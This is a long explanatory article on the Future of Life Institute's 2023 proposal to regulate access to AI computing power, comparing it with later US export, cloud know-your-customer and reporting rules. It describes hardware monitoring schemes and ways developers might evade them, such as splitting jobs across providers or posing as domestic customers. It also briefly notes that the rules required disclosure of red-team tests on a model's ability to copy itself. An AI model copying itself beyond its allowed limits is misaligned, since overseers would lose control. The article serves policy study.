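# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal to regulate access to computing power

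## Why computing power became a target for AI regulation before April 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, works on the large-scale risks of new technologies, especially AI. On 12 April 2023 it published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief for governments. The second of the brief's seven recommendations was to regulate access to computing power. US agencies later wrote several rules that resemble parts of that recommendation. It is hard to tell whether FLI influenced those rules, because academic researchers, staff at an AI company and two US administrations had already set out many of the same ideas in writing.

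### Compute, chips and clouds

"Compute" usually means the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system. A training run is the one continuous computation that produces a model's parameters, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). A machine's speed is the number of those operations it performs each second (FLOP/s). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Google's later PaLM took about eight times as many, according to figures that Shavit (2023) collected in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of early 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a single H100 would need about ten years to train GPT-3 and about eighty to train PaLM.

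A single chip would take too long, so developers network hundreds or thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one computation for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links to each other. These links are a large part of the difference between an AI chip and the graphics card in a gaming computer. A developer can buy a cluster or rent one from a cloud provider, a company whose customers run their own software on its servers over the internet. US rules call this service "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS.

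Heim and Anderljung (2022) reported in *Future of Compute Review* that the compute used in leading AI training runs had grown 55 million-fold in 12 years and was doubling every six months. Developers paid for it because larger runs had fairly reliably produced more capable models.

### The case for regulating compute

The argument for regulating computing power starts from that link between size and capability. If the largest training runs produce the most powerful models, a government worried about new and poorly understood abilities can monitor a handful of very large projects and leave everyone else alone. Chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI. They are physical objects that can be counted, and a large run needs a great many of them, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied and skilled people can change jobs. Chips also come from very few suppliers, which limits the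 number of companies a government has to deal with.

An early version of this case reached the UK government in August 2022, when it was reviewing the country's computing needs. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) had five authors, who came from the University of Cambridge, the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the AI company Anthropic, which employed two of them. The submission recommended giving academics more compute, partly so that people outside the companies could scrutinize commercial research. It also recommended that the government look into monitoring and governing how AI developers use compute, and outlined a "tiered" scheme in which developers who used more compute would have heavier duties. The submission is one of the few known precursors of FLI's brief, which later referred readers to it for details of how a government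 could monitor compute.

The UK review, when it appeared, gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. Several of the same people objected. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, spelled out what they had wanted:

- users of a public research cluster would have to demonstrate responsible use, or accept outside review, before getting larger amounts of compute;
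- companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps voluntarily at first, and might later need a license for them;
- compute providers would run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest AI customers, as banks do to thwart money laundering.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale, so government monitoring of large training runs had some support within the AI industry.

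Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for regulating compute, after the FLI brief. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable (a government can keep particular people from getting it) and quantifiable. These properties do not make compute a measure of danger. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and an observer outside the building cannot tell which is happening. Small models can also do harm, and anyone who obtains a large model's parameters can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

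Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and chips. Supporters of compute rules can answer that the newest abilities still tend to appear first in the largest training runs. That is a good reason to monitor those runs, but it helps much less with stopping existing abilities from spreading.

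### How a government could check a training run

A rule on AI training runs does little if developers can break it without being detected. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, addressed this problem in a March 2023 paper that FLI cites for its proposal on chips. He compares checking training runs to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and international inspectors check which one a country is doing. His design assumes that a developer, possibly a government with skilled hackers, would break the rule if it could still appear to comply.

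The first is on the chip, where the firmware, its built-in control software, briefly freezes the work at random moments and copies the piece of the model then in memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice only the original data can reproduce. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a fake model just beforehand. The chip would have to run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

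The second part takes place at the data center. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every fingerprint found on a chip, the developer must produce a matching transcript, and the two sides then verify, without exposing trade secrets, that this training would have produced that snapshot. An inspector can learn from the transcript how much compute the run used, or whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. Verification is the hardest step, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and would not give exactly the same result. The method therefore depends on tests that use less compute, which researchers had yet to work out.

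Third, governments track who owns each chip, starting from the few companies that make them, so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock. Inspectors then pick chips at random from the register, confirm the serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering. They inspect the chips in person because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, usually by damaging it in ways that an inspector would notice. Shavit would have preferred chips to report their logs remotely, and thought this might deter most developers.

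The number of visits is manageable because a single incriminating chip is enough. If a fraction *q* of all chips carries evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that *s* random inspections all miss it is (1 − *q*)ˢ. To catch the run with 90% probability, inspectors need

$$s \ge \frac{\log(0.1)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

Shavit considers a hypothetical future with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a prohibited training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 30 days, that run would occupy roughly 1,300 chips, or one in 8,000. Catching it within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have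 to examine about 24,300 chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, but only 60 to catch one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The arithmetic is encouraging, but it assumes that every chip keeps logs. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also do other intensive work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish it from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that an owner agreed to have monitored. Shavit acknowledged that he was offering a list of open problems rather than a finished system. In the spring of 2023, a regulator could have funded research on this design but could not have required anyone to install it.

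### What US law already covered

By April 2023, US law already restricted AI chips, but for a different reason. The main instrument was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rule took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It required companies to get a license to send certain high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would deny most applications by default. BIS cited China's military modernization, nuclear and other weapons design, and surveillance of its citizens as reasons for the rule, but not accidents with powerful AI models.

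The export controls depended on a chip's destination. A company in California could buy ten thousand of the restricted chips and train any model on them without telling anyone, and sales to most other countries needed no license either. The rule was a coherent way to keep hardware out of China, but it wasn't designed to track who was training what and was almost useless for that purpose.

It also did not cover rented chips. In January 2009, replying to a letter from the previous October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception was for a provider who knew that the service would directly assist certain missile programs or the making of chemical or biological weapons.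 The opinion predates the boom in AI chips, but the same reasoning applied to them, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still pay to use one that stayed abroad.

On 9 March 2023 the Financial Times reported, in *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, that iFlytek, a voice recognition company Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, according to two of its employees. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that companies could train models on chips they could not buy by renting them long term. According to the summary in *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, an employee of an unnamed US company that offered A100s to Chinese customers said its lawyers saw no limit on cloud computing in the export controls.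 SenseTime, a blacklisted face recognition company, was buying hardware through subsidiaries and said it complied with international trade standards.

The report is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), agreed that the controls did not cover cloud services, but noted that the reporting did not show that the cloud provider was outside China. If the rented chips were in China, the report described the use of hardware already in the country. The legal gap was still real, and in November 2025 Chinese companies were still leasing data centers abroad in compliance with US export controls, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

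The US government already had a plan for finding out who rents computing power. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021). It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts where it found a pattern of abuse. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators arrived. The rules would not require providers to find out whether a customer was training an AI model.

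President Joe Biden's administration inherited the order and promised to implement it in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), published in March. The strategy also asked all providers to make "reasonable attempts" to secure their infrastructure against abuse. Officials and reporters soon called the policy "know your customer" (KYC), although the strategy uses that phrase only for cryptocurrency. Commerce was still working on a proposed rule later that year, long after the 180 days had run out, and the industry was fighting it. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* describes an advisory committee report, co-written by Amazon's chief security officer, which argued that capable state hackers would get around identity checks while honest customers lost privacy and Chinese cloud companies gained business. The first objection is weaker for AI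 training, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and a customer of that size is hard to overlook, unlike a hacker who needs a server for an afternoon.

### The pause letter

FLI entered this discussion with the open letter that made it famous, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which it dates to 22 March 2023. The letter asked AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 1,500 professors had signed it by the end of the month.

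The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, called on governments to set up, among other things, supervision of the most capable AI systems and a way to track "large pools of computational capability". The pause also implicitly involved computing power, because somebody had to decide which models were more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, says that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI did not specify the threshold or say who would do the tracking.

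## What the Future of Life Institute recommended in April 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the brief *Policymaking in the Pause* three weeks after the pause letter and revised it on 19 April 2023. Its recommendation on computing power fills about a page and a half, including a chart. The institute wrote that the brief's seven recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", and acknowledged that governments might need longer than a six-month pause to carry them all out.

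FLI treated compute as a measure of a model's capability, as is common, and also of the size of its risks. The chart showed GPT-4 using about 700% more compute than the next model, Google's Minerva (eight times as much), and 7,000% more than GPT-3 (71 times as much). This puts GPT-4 at roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had not released the real figure, so FLI used an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ten months later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used an Epoch figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

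### The four measures

FLI asked governments to give developers access to "large amounts of specialized computational power for AI" only after "the completion of a comprehensive risk assessment". The assessment would include a detailed plan for minimizing risks to individuals, communities and society. It would also cover risks further along the value chain, such as those from companies that build products on the model. Finally, it would ensure that AI labs check who their customers are.

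FLI gave no compute threshold, so "large amounts" could mean a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. It also did not say who would approve an assessment, or what would happen if the risks looked serious. On a literal reading, a developer could complete an assessment, conclude that its model would be dangerous, and get the chips anyway. FLI probably didn't intend that, because its separate recommendation on audits is stricter. Under that recommendation, a developer could release a high-risk system only after accredited outside auditors had certified it, and certification would require the developer to show that it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk. The difference may be partly because auditors can test a finished model, whereas anyone assessing a model before training has to predict what it will be able to do.

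FLI's recommendation on national AI agencies could have filled some of these gaps. It drew on a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek for an agency that could set thresholds (based on compute, for instance), require impact assessments and act on the risks they revealed. But FLI did not propose that such an agency decide who gets compute.

FLI wrote that the condition on access would work only if governments monitored the use of compute at data centers in their jurisdictions. It left the details to the 2022 submission to the UK's compute review and did not specify what data centers would report or how often. Monitoring matters most for companies that already own large clusters, because a check at sale or rental comes too late for them.

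FLI's most ambitious recommendation was that governments regulate the supply chain so that chip firmware could alert regulators to "unauthorized large training runs". It cited Shavit's design, in which chips keep logs that inspectors read later. A live alert is harder because the chip would need a connection to the regulator that its owner could not block. The chip would also have to detect that its small share of a computation belonged to an unapproved large AI training run. FLI did not explain how a chip could do this.

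The word "unauthorized" also implies that somebody authorizes training runs. A developer who needed approval to get the chips, and whose chips would report any unapproved run, would in practice need a license to train. FLI never called its domestic scheme a license, and in this recommendation it used the term only for US export rules.

FLI proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks by two groups of companies. AI labs would check their customers, presumably the people and companies who pay to use their models, which could catch someone misusing a finished model. High-volume suppliers of computing components, and cloud providers that rent out large amounts of compute, would check who was buying or renting the hardware. This could reveal who might be building a new model. FLI wanted the suppliers' checks partly because the export rules did not let the government see hardware accumulating inside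 the United States.

FLI described this as an "expansion" of existing KYC requirements. That description fits chip exporters, who already had to investigate their buyers, but CSET notes that those duties did not extend to cloud services. FLI also did not say whether companies should report what they learned, refuse certain customers or face penalties for skipping the checks. In banking, penalties made a large difference. Egan and Heim recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that US regulators did not enforce reporting rules under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

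### How later proposals compare

Four proposals over the next ten months were more specific. On 16 May 2023, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a paper on cloud access that examined whether export controls could stop users in China from renting restricted chips. On 25 May, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which included a licensing plan. Egan and Heim proposed their KYC scheme in October. In February 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues set out a range of options but disagreed about their merits.

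| Proposal | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Developers seeking large amounts of AI compute, chip suppliers and cloud providers | "Large amounts" of compute, with no figure | Implied, but not stated |
| CSET, May 2023 | Cloud providers, where US companies or people take part in sales to users in China | The customer's location and the type of chip | Yes, but CSET advised against the control |
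| Microsoft, May 2023 | Developers of highly capable models and operators of AI data centers | Compute at first, later the model's capabilities | Yes, by withholding a license |
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Cloud providers and their largest AI customers | Total FLOP, starting around the level of GPT-4 | Yes, for customers of concern |
| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | Varies by option, but excludes consumer hardware | Varies by option | Yes, under some options |

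Microsoft's plan is the closest to FLI's. It called for a new regulator to license both the developers of the most capable models and the data centers they use. Developers would give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and have internal and external experts test the model before release. They would also have to "know the cloud" on which their models ran, and in sensitive cases the cloud operator would have to know who was using the model. Operators might also report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

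Several people and organizations were proposing the same ideas by the middle of 2023, so the resemblance does not show that FLI influenced Microsoft. Microsoft endorsed a call for licensing that Altman had made in Congress the week before, and Egan and Heim named Microsoft and AI researchers as earlier advocates of KYC.

CSET studied a narrower problem and found even that difficult. The only legal route was through rules on how US companies and people may support restricted activities abroad. Foreign cloud providers could avoid those rules by keeping Americans off their China sales teams, so most of the burden would fall on US companies. Because providers did not have to know where their customers were, CSET concluded that controls on cloud computing would probably be ineffective without new KYC duties. This supports FLI's call for identity checks, because a government can't deny access to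 particular customers unless someone has identified them.

Egan and Heim focused on the cloud because a government cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Providers already record how many hours customers use each chip for billing, and can convert those hours into total FLOP. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer would lose access if it crossed the threshold without passing checks on its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it.

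Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government could order a provider to cut off a customer, but most customers would only have to prove who they were. FLI wanted every large developer to complete a risk assessment first. FLI also included hardware suppliers from the start, while Egan and Heim thought extending their scheme to suppliers and companies' own data centers would probably need a new executive order.

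One option that Sastry and colleagues described resembles FLI's condition on access. Cloud providers would give large amounts of compute only to developers who followed rules for reducing risk, such as submitting the results of an audit. The government would make the rules, because cloud providers profit from granting access. Another option goes well beyond FLI's firmware alerts. Chips would start a job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, each approved it with a cryptographic signature, so any of them could veto a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues called this speculative and thought perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it.

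### Compute as a proxy for danger

The most serious objection to FLI's proposal is that compute is a poor guide to risk and is getting worse every year. In May 2023, Microsoft called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted to start with a compute threshold, then soon replace it with one based on capabilities. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has mostly strengthened those doubts.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a developer in 2026 could train a model that matches GPT-4 with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models that run on a personal computer are likely to match the abilities of today's frontier models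 in less than a year.

A newer model does not always take a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 took less because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, which refines a model after the main stage of training. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total. A threshold for single training runs would miss that increase, but the data center monitoring FLI proposed might detect it.

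Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the developer used more compute to run the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

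Lowering the threshold enough to catch such cases would also block biomedical research. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, such as detecting spam and predicting protein structures. Someone could use the compute for one biomedical experiment to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them and some would accept them only alongside other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using training compute alone, partly because training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

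Supporters reasonably reply that a regulator can know the size of a training run before it starts. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is something to test, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that they can miss dangers nobody has thought of. It recommends keeping a compute threshold as the trigger and using tests to adjust it. Barnett adds that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government that waits until after training has far more hardware to monitor. But he thinks the threshold would stay effective only if governments kept lowering it and restricted research into more efficient AI, neither of which FLI asked for.

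Compute is therefore a better reason to ask a developer questions than to refuse permission. FLI's proposed risk assessment could be used to ask those questions, especially since FLI did not tie it to a fixed compute threshold that would soon be out of date. But a regulator would still have to choose a threshold and keep revising it, and the assessment would have to cover much more than compute.

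### Large firms and small ones

A permission system can also protect the companies that it regulates. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's suspicion that the pause letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate", though he did not make this complaint about the brief. Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and risk assessors over many products. Microsoft's support for licensing gives skeptics more reason to worry, because Microsoft rents out compute and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft again promised to support licensing and wider KYC checks.

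Egan and Heim replied that a high threshold would spare small companies. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and expected their scheme to cover only a handful of models at first. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough chips for a GPT-4-sized run at about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford to complete the paperwork.

This argument strongly supports identity checks for the largest customers, but it gives weaker support to FLI's proposal, which had no threshold and asked for much more than identification. The argument also weakens over time, because the rule will reach smaller companies if a government lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, and more developers will cross a fixed threshold as training runs grow. A government also can't simply exempt small firms, because, as *The California Report on Frontier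 AI Policy* notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may be fairly small by measures such as number of employees.

Concentrated power in government is also a problem. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and that officials with a veto might block useful research. They recommend judicial review, public reports and whistleblower protection. FLI's recommendation on compute includes no such safeguards and no right of appeal.

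### Privacy

Monitoring could expose personal information and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues note that AI companies often keep the amount of compute used for a model confidential, because competitors could use it to estimate the cost of a similar model. A government database of large training runs would be an attractive target for spies.

Cloud computing can be regulated with fairly good protection for customers' privacy. Egan and Heim's scheme uses billing records and does not require the provider to look at a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can also use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. Such rules need not affect ordinary computer users. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips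 produced in 2022.

Billing records show how much compute a customer used, but FLI's risk assessment is about what the customer is building. A provider can ask customers what they are building but has trouble checking the answer, and some cloud services use hardware that prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data. Customers could also split a large job among several providers to stay below the threshold. To catch them, competing companies would have to compare customer lists, which could raise antitrust and privacy problems. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers the companies share.

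FLI's firmware alerts would be more intrusive than cloud records, because they would also cover chips that a company owns and runs in its own building. Sastry and colleagues suggest that future chips might send a regulator only a single bit of information, showing whether a computation followed the rules, but the technology is unproven. Ansari considers it necessary to monitor how people use finished models, because training thresholds miss so much. That would raise still greater privacy concerns, since it could mean examining individual queries.

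## What US reporting rules took up in 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023, six and a half months after the brief, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order covers many subjects, including the sale of synthetic DNA and the labeling of AI-generated images. Section 4.2, which deals with computing power, called for AI developers, owners of large computing clusters and cloud providers to report to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2023).

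### Reports to the Commerce Department

| Who reports | What triggers the report | What the report contains | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Training plans, security measures, who holds the model's parameters, safety test results | Defense Production Act |
| Owners of clusters | A cluster in one data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Defense Production Act |
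| US cloud providers | A foreign customer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

These thresholds applied until Commerce chose its own, and the order told the department to keep them up to date.

The developers' reports covered "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. The order used the amount of computation as a stand-in for these abilities.

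Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the government published guidance on red-team testing, they had to disclose any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order set no standard for models to meet.

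The cluster report was shorter but applied more widely. Any company, other organization or individual with a large enough cluster had to report it, whatever they used it for.

The order used two laws because it dealt with two kinds of company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from American industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, notes that an order driven by concerns such as discrimination and lost jobs relied on a Cold War law for this power. The cloud reports relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions, under a national emergency about foreign hacking declared in 2015. This helps explain why they covered only foreign customers.

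### How large the thresholds were

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, so it takes about 100,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold of 10²⁰. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they achieve 40% of their peak speed, the time such a cluster needs to reach the model threshold is

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

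The smallest cluster that an owner had to report could therefore train the smallest reportable model in about a month. The same cluster could have trained GPT-4 in about six days, if the estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind FLI's chart is right. FLI's proposed pause would have applied to anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the order required a report on a general-purpose model only if its developer used at least about four and a half times as much compute as GPT-4 had needed.

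The duty was aimed at future models. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes it as covering models trained with more computing power than any to date. Almost a year after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

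The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. A hundred H100s could reach it in the same 29 days, so a well-funded research group could plausibly have crossed it.

Cloud providers' reports would have missed some large models, because the order's temporary definition covered a large model only if it was also trained on a large cluster. A foreign customer who rented 50,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, but the provider would not have had to report it because the cluster was too small. An American company that trained the same model on the same chips would have had to report it as a developer.

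### The January 2024 cloud rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules for cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, covered both the new AI reports and the customer checks that Commerce had been required to propose since Executive Order 13984 in 2021. The public had until 29 April to comment.

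Under the proposal, every US cloud provider and reseller would have a customer identification program. They would collect each customer's contact, payment and internet details and work out which customers were foreign. They would then verify the identity of the foreign ones, including anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would decide how to verify customers and what to do when verification failed, such as refusing, monitoring or closing the account. They would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account.

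Foreign resellers of American cloud services would need similar programs. If a US provider learned that a reseller had no such program, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could lead to a foreign customer training a large model with abilities useful to hackers. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. BIS planned to set the exact technical conditions later.

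Providers could not avoid this duty by ignoring the evidence, because BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

Commerce could also bar or restrict foreign accounts, but only if it found that a particular foreign person had a pattern of using or supplying American cloud services for hacking, or that a significant number of people in a foreign country were doing so. Training a very large model was not a reason to refuse service.

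### Objections to checking cloud customers

Many of the objections to customer checks date from 2021, when Commerce asked for advice on carrying out Trump's order and received 21 comments. Most commenters generally supported verifying identities, but some thought skilled hackers would evade the checks. Commerce argued for the rule by saying that attackers rent American servers briefly and move on, often through foreign resellers who may not know who their customers are. By the time investigators get a court order, there may be no useful record to collect.

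A customer training AI could most easily have avoided the checks by posing as American, because providers had to collect information from Americans but did not have to verify it. BIS seems to have recognized this problem, because it asked whether the information would let providers tell foreign customers from others. The rule also did not count foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as "US providers", as several commenters had requested. A customer could therefore have rented from a subsidiary without being reported, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

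Most commenters also expected substantial costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated them at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The low figure is based on a core group of 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS thought the rule would not affect. The burden per customer looks small, since BIS expected an employee to spend about 20 minutes on identification, verification and record-keeping.

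Some companies feared that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive business to cloud providers in other countries. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consider the competitive harm before imposing restrictions. It also proposed to exempt providers from the identification rules if they followed approved security practices, although some commenters thought exemptions would defeat the rules' purpose.

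The privacy objections concerned European and Californian data protection laws. BIS replied that these laws either did not protect the information or allowed its collection for this purpose. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers and required providers to limit access to the records. But the rule, though aimed at foreign hackers, would still have made companies collect personal details from every American customer. BIS asked whether providers should have to delete those records once they established that an account was entirely American, but did not propose requiring it.

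### The survey and the September 2024 rule

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a final rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so the public cannot tell how much the government learned.

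A proposal in the Federal Register (2024), published on 11 September, would have turned this single survey into a quarterly requirement. Companies would email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large cluster that they had or planned within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

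BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. The order had counted only machines in a single data center, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by dividing its chips between two buildings. The September rule dropped that condition but raised the minimum speed of the links between machines to 300 gigabits per second. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and required owners to ignore "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some calculations. Biological models would get a separate survey.

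BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. A company that can buy 100,000 AI chips can spare that much staff time.

The more serious objection was to the principle. In early reactions collected by the libertarian magazine Reason (2023), the investor Paul Graham thought the order put the government on course to regulate private individuals' computing at an exponential rate. Computers do keep getting faster, so a fixed threshold covers more people over time. But a single H100 would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of its peak speed, and Commerce could raise the threshold long before it affected anyone's home computer, though nothing in the order guaranteed that it would. Jeff Amico objected that the order treated a neutral technology as a dangerous resource. That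 fairly describes the requirement to report clusters, which applied even to an owner with no plans to train an AI model.

The government's main justification was military. Manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and BIS argued that the government needed to know whether American companies were producing enough advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. The government also wanted warning of abilities that an enemy could use, such as helping to develop weapons. The Defense Production Act made this emphasis almost unavoidable, but it gave the reports a very different purpose from FLI's. BIS wrote that they would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of advanced models, which FLI had asked companies to pause.

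Other critics thought the reports did too little. The article in Lawfare called them a welcome first step but said that building an apartment block still involved more public oversight than building a frontier AI model.

Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the September rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. The known result of all three reporting duties was the January survey.

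### How the rules compare with FLI's four measures

The rules required developers to tell the government about their plans and test results, but developers did not need permission to continue. If the results were alarming, BIS could ask more questions but could not use the reporting rule to stop the training. The rules did not adopt FLI's central idea, that developers should complete a risk assessment before they get large amounts of compute.

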